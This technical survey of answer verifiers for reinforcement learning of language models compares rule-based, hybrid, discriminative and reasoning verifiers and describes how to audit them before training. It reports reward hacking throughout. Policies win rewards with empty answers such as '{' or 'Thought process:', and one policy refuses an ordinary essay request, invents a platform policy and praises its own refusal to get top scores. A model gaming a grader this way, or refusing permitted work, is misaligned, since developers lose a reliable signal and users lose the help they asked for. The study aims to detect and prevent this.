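To test three rule-based verifiers, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o label them. On the strongest model's answers, all three verifiers had a precision of about 99% or higher, but they differed in recall, the share of correct answers they accepted.

| Rule-based verifier | Average recall, four maths datasets | Recall on the hardest maths dataset | Recall on general science |
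|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The study's headline recall of 86% matches only the result for the VERL verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers can parse mathematical notation and reject about half as many correct answers. A developer using simple rules for maths should therefore try better rules before adding a second model. Better rules aren't enough in general science, where the best of the three verifiers still rejected 42% of correct answers.

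Rule-based verifiers need almost no compute, and a policy can't use persuasive wording to get an empty answer accepted. They can still contain exploitable mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found one maths checker accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

### A second look at rejected answers

A hybrid verifier's error rates follow from those of its two stages. Let $a_r$ and $b_r$ be the rules' false acceptance and false rejection rates. Let $a_m$ and $b_m$ be the learned verifier's rates on the answers that the rules have rejected. The hybrid's rates are then

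$$a = a_r + (1-a_r)\,a_m, \qquad b = b_r\,b_m$$

A right answer loses its reward only if both stages reject it, so the false rejection rates multiply. A wrong answer is rewarded if either stage accepts it, so the false acceptance rates nearly add. With good rules, $a_r$ is close to zero and $a$ is almost equal to $a_m$, so the hybrid accepts wrong answers about as often as its learned verifier would alone. The rules reject a lone "{" but then pass it to the learned verifier, so they don't protect against exploits of that verifier.

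In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues applied the Hugging Face rules first, then had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in verification, recheck the answers the rules rejected. On DeepscaleR, their maths training dataset, the model recovered half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, which raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%. Precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. About 30% of the rejected answers that the model accepted were wrong, so the model was much less reliable than the combined system.

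The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0% on six maths benchmarks before training. It reached 55.0% with a rule-based verifier alone and 57.3% with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. The 2.3-point gap didn't close when training continued. The two post-training scores each come from the best checkpoint of a single run, which took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs.

On general science, where rules miss far more, the gain was larger. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 45.0% with another small generative verifier behind the rules and 41.4% with rules alone, a difference of about seven of the benchmark's 198 graduate-level questions.

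The learned part of a hybrid verifier can use less compute than this. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined 226,000 answers that a common rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it can't be compared directly with a false rejection rate. The verifier usually rejected correct answers because they contained natural language or differed in formatting or notation.

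They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 labelled examples to look at each rejected answer and output only "True" or "False". This model, TinyV, added 6% to the training time. They also built a version that wrote an analysis first, but it was too slow for reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy after training | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
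|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues assembled because the answers are hard for rules to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Grading may explain part of this difference, because a language model graded HardVerify-Math and the rules graded the rest, so a right answer in an unusual format earned credit only on HardVerify-Math. The training questions also favoured TinyV, since the rules had wrongly rejected answers to each of the 5,000 questions.

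Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. This is the most important error rate for a hybrid verifier.

### The more accurate verifier that failed

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the learned verifier in their hybrid, a small reasoning model. They sampled its judgements, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

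This was the verifier whose training reward pulled away from the oracle reward near iteration 450. Before the collapse, the policy's best score was 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone and worse than with the original model. The same thing happened on two other datasets:

| Training data | Benchmark | Rules alone | Fine-tuned generative verifier | Divergence began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (maths) | Six maths benchmarks | 55.0% | 55.6% | about iteration 450 |
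| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | Six maths benchmarks | 58.7% | 55.5% | about step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4% | 35.9% | about step 200 |

On science, the policy finished slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before any training.

One of the verifier's written judgements shows how an almost empty answer could pass. The reference was 0.3 and the policy had answered "{". The verifier took the missing number from the reference, treated the answer as a set containing 0.3, and marked it correct on the grounds that a set with one element is equivalent to that element.

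Fine-tuning a generative verifier doesn't always lead to hacking. The verifier that did well on science, general-verifier, is also a fine-tuned generative model with 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues report no hacking with it, and on Skywork-OR1 it raised the policy's score from 58.7% to 60.6%. But it accepted many of the worthless answers they planted in direct tests, so a stronger policy might have exploited it.

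### A discriminative verifier in the same place

xVerify, a discriminative verifier, best resisted those planted answers. Huang and colleagues added its 3-billion-parameter version after the rule-based checks and trained on DeepscaleR again.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
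| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2% |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

The gap stayed below 0.004 at every listed checkpoint, including those after the point where the fine-tuned generative verifier had failed. Final accuracy on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, was slightly above the 20.4% reached with the first hybrid. That lead means little, because the score fell from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400 of the same run.

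They offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that a generative verifier writes text before reaching a verdict, and the policy's answer can steer that text. The judgement about "{" fits this explanation, since the error arose in the reasoning. The second is that a discriminative verifier is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which should teach it to ignore superficial features. A generative verifier is trained to produce whole passages of text, so it may pick up accidental links between an answer's style and the verdict.

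Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either, because the two verifiers differed in more than whether they wrote out their reasoning. xVerify was twice as large, and its training data came from 15 models and included many deliberate variations in answer format. It also had higher precision on the rejected DeepscaleR answers, at 84% against 69%. Size alone probably doesn't explain its robustness, because a version with 0.5 billion parameters resisted the planted answers just as well. The training data might explain it. A fair test would fine-tune one base model twice on the same labels, once with reasoning and once without, and then train several policies against each verifier.

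A single 550-step run, with one policy on one maths dataset, is enough reason to try a discriminative verifier first when a reference answer exists. It doesn't show that discriminative verifiers are safe in general, and the experiments without reference answers described below are strong evidence that they aren't.

### Why accuracy gains shrink in training

The results for xVerify also show that a much more accurate verifier can improve the policy only slightly. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained xVerify on 43,204 examples to find the final answer in a long response and compare it with the reference. On their test set, the 3-billion-parameter version judged 97.3% of answers correctly, against 65.9% for Math-Verify. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as a reward produced a policy only 0.8 points better.

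The 31-point advantage over Math-Verify is partly due to the test set, which includes classification and multiple-choice questions that Math-Verify was never designed to judge. It judged only 29.7% of classification answers correctly and did badly on multiple choice. On maths, which it was built for, the gap was less than 10 points (96.2% to 86.7%).

A hybrid shrinks the advantage further, because the learned verifier affects only the answers that the rules reject. Fine-tuning raised the small reasoning model's recall on rejected DeepscaleR answers from 50% to 58%. But the rules had wrongly rejected only 6.5% of correct answers, so the hybrid's overall recall rose just from 96.8% to 97.3%.

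The policy can also learn to avoid many false rejections on its own, as it did in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with Math-Verify learned to put its answer in a box. A test on a fixed set of answers counts every badly formatted answer against the rule-based verifier, although most such answers may disappear early in training.

The remaining false rejections matter most when the rules have rejected every right answer in a group, because the group then provides no training signal. If the rules accept two of three right answers, GRPO still reinforces those two, and recovering the third changes little. Xu and colleagues found that early in training the rules accepted no answers on about 50% of questions, while the more accurate labels showed no right answers on only 35%. A better verifier can help most on the roughly 15% of questions that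 make up the difference, a share that shrank as training went on.

Accuracy matters much more when a verifier is bad enough to send training in the wrong direction. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built a test set of 2,000 answers with labels checked by people, half of them right and half wrong. They then used verifiers of different accuracy to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths:

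| Learned verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | better |

The policy's decline under the Qwen3-1.7B verifier is surprising. On a test set where half the answers are correct, $J$ equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.62 for this verifier. If its errors were random, the policy should still have improved, but more slowly. The decline suggests that the errors followed a pattern the policy could learn, or that the verifier did worse on the policy's answers than on the test set.

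The threshold lies between 81% and 92%, but Yan and colleagues tested no verifiers in between and used only one small policy. It also doesn't apply to rule-based verifiers. Math-Verify scored 67.0% on VerifyBench, mainly because of multiple-choice and text answers, yet researchers have trained good maths policies with it. Such a benchmark is useful for excluding learned verifiers that score much below 90%. Among the rest, resistance to exploits is a better basis for choosing than another point or two of accuracy.

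### Reasoning verifiers

A reasoning verifier is a generative verifier that reasons at length before giving its verdict. When there is a reference answer, this helps mainly on difficult comparisons. On the ordinary VerifyBench questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.2%, compared with 94.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length by default. On a harder set of answers on which five other models had disagreed, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 79.7%. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks from 96.2% to 95.9%. On their main test set, it raised the cost from $13.09 to $20.15.

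The case for reasoning looks stronger when there is no reference answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions such as requests for essays and advice. Their oracle was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored each response from 0 to 9. They used its scores to fine-tune verifiers with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some verifiers gave a score directly. Others learned to imitate the oracle's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the oracle's.

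Policies exploited the direct-scoring verifiers at every size tested. The training reward climbed towards 9 while the oracle's score fell, and a larger verifier only delayed this. A KL penalty didn't prevent it, and neither did giving the verifier an oracle-written rubric for each instruction. With reasoning verifiers of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the oracle's score kept rising until training ended.

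| Verifier | Agreement with the oracle before policy training | Oracle's score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, direct score with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning without the imitation stage | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure corrected for chance, multiplied by 100. Anyone choosing a verifier by these figures would have chosen wrongly, since the 14-billion-parameter model agreed with the oracle more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model did. Hacking was also much worse with verifiers that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning than with those that wrote about 200, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

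The rising scores also came from an exploit. They rose slowly for most of the run, then began to climb fast somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues read responses from the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped helping. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal and invented a policy banning this kind of essay. The oracle treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and scored the refusal 9. All 100 responses the researchers inspected used this strategy.

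Rewriting the oracle's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of responses in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On creative writing, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time, which put it just above DeepSeek-R1.

The policy therefore still exploited the reasoning verifiers, but without a visible disagreement between the training reward and the oracle reward. A developer who monitored only those two rewards would have seen both rise and concluded that the run was going well. Imitation is a likely cause. A verifier that learns to copy the oracle's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so the same tricks work on both. The verifiers trained without the imitation stage had different weaknesses, and the oracle reward did reveal the hacking in those runs. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, but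 it also comes from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether an unrelated model would have made the same mistake.

These results also limit the case for discriminative verifiers. The direct-scoring models wrote no reasoning that a response could steer, yet policies exploited all of them. xVerify's task was easier because it only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference from the verifier's prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Writing a reference answer, where the task allows one, may therefore protect the reward more than the kind of verifier does.

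Reasoning verifiers also require a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed 32 GPUs to run the verifier, as many as they used to train the policy, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another option is to have no verifier. In VeriFree, a method that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, and the reward is the probability that the policy then gives to the reference answer $y^*$. If $y^*$ is the only correct answer, this equals the average reward from an exact-match check:

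$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

An exact-match check scores one sampled answer as 0 or 1. VeriFree directly computes the average of that score, which is the probability of the reference answer, and so removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Because no verifier judges the response, an opener such as "Thought process:" raises the reward only if it makes the reference answer more likely.

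But the reward gives no credit for other correct wordings. Suppose the reference is "heart attack" and, after sound reasoning, the policy would write "myocardial infarction" 70% of the time and "heart attack" 20% of the time. It would be right 90% of the time but receive a reward of only 0.2. Worse reasoning would receive a higher reward if it led to the reference's wording more often. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped VeriFree only slightly.

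RLPR, a related method, replaces the probability of the whole answer with the average probability of its tokens, so one unexpected word in a longer reference no longer brings the reward close to zero. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01, the probability of the whole answer is below 0.01, while the average is 0.89. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a learned verifier and 61% for rules. Probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, so they suit short answers with fairly standard wording.

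### Choices by task

| Task | First choice | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with a single number as the answer | Rules that parse mathematical notation | Almost no false acceptances, at negligible cost | Right answers in formats the rules don't cover |
| Maths with expressions, sets or units | The same rules, backed by a small discriminative verifier | Recovers many wrongly rejected answers for little extra time | The learned verifier's false acceptances pass into the reward |
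| Science or medicine with a short reference answer | A discriminative verifier, with rules in front for numerical answers | Rules alone reject 40% or more of right answers | Little evidence from training outside maths |
| Answers that take several steps of working to compare | A reasoning verifier for the cases that simpler checks leave in doubt | More accurate on contested answers | High cost, and reasoning that an answer can steer |
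| Short answers with standard wording and no reliable verifier | The policy's probability of the reference answer | No verdict to exploit | Too little credit for correct paraphrases |
| Essays, advice and other tasks with no reference | A reasoning verifier, with people reading samples throughout training | Policies exploited direct scoring at every size tested | Responses that fool the verifier and the oracle alike |

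## Testing a verifier before training starts

Developers need to test a verifier with the policy they plan to train, because neither the kind of verifier nor its accuracy on a test set settles whether that policy will exploit it. They first label a sample of the policy's own answers and measure the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on them. Next they submit several kinds of worthless answers, measure how often the verifier accepts each kind, and count how often the policy writes that kind unprompted. They combine these two figures into an exposure score for each kind and use the scores to rank the risks.

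The audit takes little compute compared with training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the audits took about 12 hours on a small GPU, and the main experiment took about 175 hours on a larger one.

### Error rates on the policy's own answers

The sample should be the policy's answers to training questions, because the verifier's error rates change with both the policy and the questions. Where rules can check the answers, they can supply the labels. Lyu and colleagues did this for maths problems with whole-number answers and compared the rules with blind hand labels on 200 answers. The rules and the hand labels agreed on 195, and the other five were right answers that the policy had not put in a box.

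Where rules fail, people have to label the answers. Zhao and colleagues had five of their researchers label 500 answers and took the majority view. The labellers could use search engines but not language models, which might have made the same mistakes as the verifier.

A small sample can miss rare errors. If a verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The false rejection rate is harder to measure on hard questions because correct answers are rare. A policy that is right 10% of the time has to generate about 3,000 answers to produce 300 correct ones.

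Developers should also count the answers that the verifier failed to parse. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) submitted 80 faulty tool calls to a common checker for structured data, and it accepted none. It had also failed to parse any of them, so it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format. Ray therefore recommends reporting the false acceptance rate with the shares of answers accepted and parsed.

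A verifier can do very well on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit, as the four main verifiers that Lyu and colleagues tested show:

| Verifier | J on the policy's own answers | Worthless answers it accepted | Hard-question runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.97 | None on more than 0.4% of problems | 0 of 3 |
| Fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues | 0.96 | "{" on 63%, "Thought process:" on 61% | 3 of 3 |
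| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.93 | A bare claim to be provable from unnamed theorems, on 90% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.87 | "{" on 13%, "Thought process:" on 37% | 1 of 3 |

The verifier with the lowest $J$ was exploited less than the two above it. The exploit is too rare in the starting policy's answers to affect $J$, as was the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments.

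### Submitting worthless answers

Zhao and colleagues began testing verifiers with worthless answers after their own training run collapsed. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE (a simpler relative of GRPO) with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When they then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.0% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked about 90% of these empty answers correct.

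They then submitted ten answers with no content to a range of verifiers: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The verifiers also received the question and the reference answer. The table gives the false acceptance rate on each dataset, averaged over the ten answers. It also gives the highest rate for any one answer on any dataset.

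| Verifier | Mixed subjects | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
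| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuned verifier from Su and colleagues | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

The averages don't show the worst cases. On AIME problems, general-verifier accepted the answer "Solution" 0.1% of the time but "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time. A policy needs to find only one answer that the verifier wrongly accepts, so the highest rate matters more than the average.

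A verifier's results on one dataset can also fail to predict its results on another. Claude Sonnet 4 looked safe on questions from mixed subjects but accepted a blank space on more than half of the AIME problems. OpenAI o1 had a false acceptance rate near zero on AIME but did worst on GSM8K, which is much easier. The audit should therefore use the questions that the policy will train on.

### Verifier size, written reasoning and the question

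Zhao and colleagues found that larger verifiers weren't consistently safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest false acceptance rate, but it was useless as a verifier because its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.10). False acceptance rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. They recommend mid-sized verifiers, but this pattern comes from one family of models. Llama-3-8B accepted about 77% of the worthless answers, nearly as many as the 70-billion-parameter version.

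They also tried two changes to how the verifier worked. In one, the verifier reasoned in writing and gave five verdicts, and they used the majority verdict. In the other, they left the question out of the prompt, which then contained only the response and the reference answer.

| Average false acceptance | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
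|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger model on general questions but made the smaller one much worse on GSM8K. The test changed reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't show which was responsible. Voting alone probably wouldn't stop a verifier from wrongly accepting answers. If each verdict wrongly accepts an answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time.

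Leaving out the question nearly eliminated false acceptance on maths for the larger model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. They can't do this without the question. The change helped the larger model much less on NaturalReasoning, where a verifier often needs the question to tell whether two long answers mean the same thing.

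Leaving out the question isn't a reliable fix, even on maths. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the question, it accepted "Thought process:" on 12% of MATH problems and none of the GSM8K problems. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question but used a different prompt, which let the model write before giving its verdict, and it accepted the same phrase on 86% of their maths problems. The two studies also used different problems, but the gap is large enough that an audit should use exactly the prompt, sampling settings and method of reading the verdict that training will use.

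### Newer verifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested models that are now old: Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 from 2024, GPT-4o and o1 through a January 2025 version of OpenAI's interface, and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025.

Open models newer than Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were not clearly better. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) submitted the same ten answers to Qwen3-30B, which accepted at least one of them on 82.9% of MATH questions and 98.3% of GSM8K questions. For Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 60.7% and 92.2%. These figures can't be compared directly with the averages above, because a verifier that accepts each answer only occasionally may still accept at least one of the ten on many questions.

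Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 with 14 worthless answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but refused nearly everything else, so it would have passed an audit that left out "{".

### How often the policy writes them

Lyu and colleagues express exposure as a number of rewards per training step. If the policy writes $N$ answers per step, a share $p$ of them follow some pattern, and the verifier accepts that pattern with probability $f$, then the pattern earns on average

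$$N \times p \times f$$

rewards per step. Their training steps had 256 answers, eight to each of 32 questions, which gives for three imaginary patterns:

| How often the policy writes it | How often the verifier accepts it | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of answers | 60% | 3.1 |
| 0.5% of answers | 95% | 1.2 |
| Never in 4,000 sampled answers | 95% | below 0.2 |

In a test of the verifier alone, the second and third patterns would tie for the top rank, although the first pattern earns more than twice as many rewards as either of them. The limit is 0.2 because of the sample size. A pattern that doesn't appear in 4,000 answers could still make up 0.075% of the policy's output.

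To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that wrote worthless answers more often. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer they studied. A verifier that accepted all of these would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step on average. So they first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. They made three starting policies this way and rotated each kind's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%, so that they could test the same verifier on the same kind of answer at three frequencies.

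They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven verifiers. Twenty-four runs covered each combination of the four main verifiers, hard or easy questions, and the three starting policies. Nine more used the three other verifiers, and three used a policy with no planted answers. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of the policy's output made up of wrong, accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

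| Score calculated before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top | AUROC in the 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy scored below 0.5 because policies exploited some of the more accurate verifiers more. The comparison puts accuracy at somewhat of a disadvantage because it has only one value per verifier. The false acceptance rate has an AUROC close to exposure's because the verifiers almost never accepted most patterns, and both scores are low for those patterns. Exposure is better at identifying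 which pattern the policy will exploit first.

In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. Exposure also explains why policies in Huang and colleagues' study exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it came from. The starting policies were identical, but the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" and "Thought process:" much more often, so those patterns had more exposure.

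In the main runs, the policy did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92, but this is not a safe level for longer training. Patterns typically took off after earning a few hundred rewards (234 to 804). At 1.2 rewards per step, a pattern would earn about 365 rewards in 300 steps even if the policy never wrote it more often, so it might well take off in a run of 1,000 steps. Time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and the fitted curve puts takeoff near step 90 for the pattern with 3.1 rewards per step.

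The main weakness of this evidence is that Lyu and colleagues planted the worthless answers, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any real dataset should contain. They partly addressed this in six further runs, each with only two planted patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler scores. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs, although exploitation came earlier than the curve's central estimate. These runs still used a single small policy on maths with whole-number answers, and the policy trained without planted answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

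### Why hard questions carry more risk

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard questions, which the starting policy had answered correctly once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of the 12 matched pairs of main runs, exploitation occurred on the hard questions but not on the easy ones.

Part of the reason is the extra weight that GRPO gives to a lone accepted answer. When the verifier accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage, under the convention that divides by seven instead of eight, of

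$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A lone accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47, while each of six accepted answers gets 0.54. The same worthless answer moves the policy more than four times as far when nothing else in its group earns a reward. In the actual runs, the vulnerable verifiers at first accepted about a fifth of answers to hard questions and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, and the advantage of an accepted answer was about 2.6 times as large on the hard questions.

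The overall acceptance rate also decides whether a pattern gains at all. If the verifier accepts a share $q_0$ of the policy's answers and accepts the pattern with probability $f$, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{f - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

The pattern that the verifier accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of +1.0 on hard questions ($q_0 = 0.2$) but −0.08 on easy ones ($q_0 = 0.64$), so training slowly discourages it there. The pattern accepted 95% of the time has a positive advantage on both (+1.9 and +0.6), which makes it the greater danger on easy questions despite its lower exposure. Multiplying each pattern's average advantage by its frequency gave an AUROC of 0.993, slightly better than exposure alone.

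Developers should therefore measure exposure separately on the hardest questions they plan to use. The hard and easy sets in this experiment came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

Blocking the most dangerous pattern with a rule before training may not prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions, then repeated four runs with one pattern always rejected. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false acceptance rate. This changed nothing, because the policy had exploited a different pattern in the original runs and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original runs.

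Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while false acceptance alone predicted it in none. The miss involved a fake system message that the verifier accepted 30% of the time. The verifier accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the message had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In one run against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By the end, "Thought process:" had replaced "{", although its exposure before training was only a third as high. The verifier accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Once most responses in a group are "{", the average acceptance rate is close to 69%, so only a response accepted more often than that can become more common. Five other runs also had a later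 exploit, and in each the verifier accepted it more often than the first.

A developer should first fix the weaknesses with the highest exposure, but also fix any pattern that the verifier almost always accepts, even if the policy rarely writes it.

### Features of real answers

The patterns above replace the whole answer, but many verifier weaknesses involve something added to a real attempt, such as praise for the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such weaknesses by adding a reward bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings and saw exploitation in six, starting between steps 68 and 478.

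Policies found a feature sooner when it tended to occur in good answers. Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs where the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and after step 450 in the two where the odds of finding it in a good answer were only about half as high. Ordinary learning probably makes a feature of good answers more common before the bonus has much effect, and measuring exposure at the start of training misses that increase. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from simple rarity, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why the other two settings showed no exploitation.

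The audit should record how often such features occur and whether they tend to appear in right or wrong answers. Those that tend to appear in right answers may spread sooner, but the phrase experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that they do less damage.

### Verifiers that give scores

If a verifier gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the audit has to check whether it ranks better answers above worse ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measure this by the selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as half. For a yes-or-no verifier with false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $b$, judging one right and one wrong answer independently, it equals

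$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big] = \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

A selection error of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a $J$ of zero.

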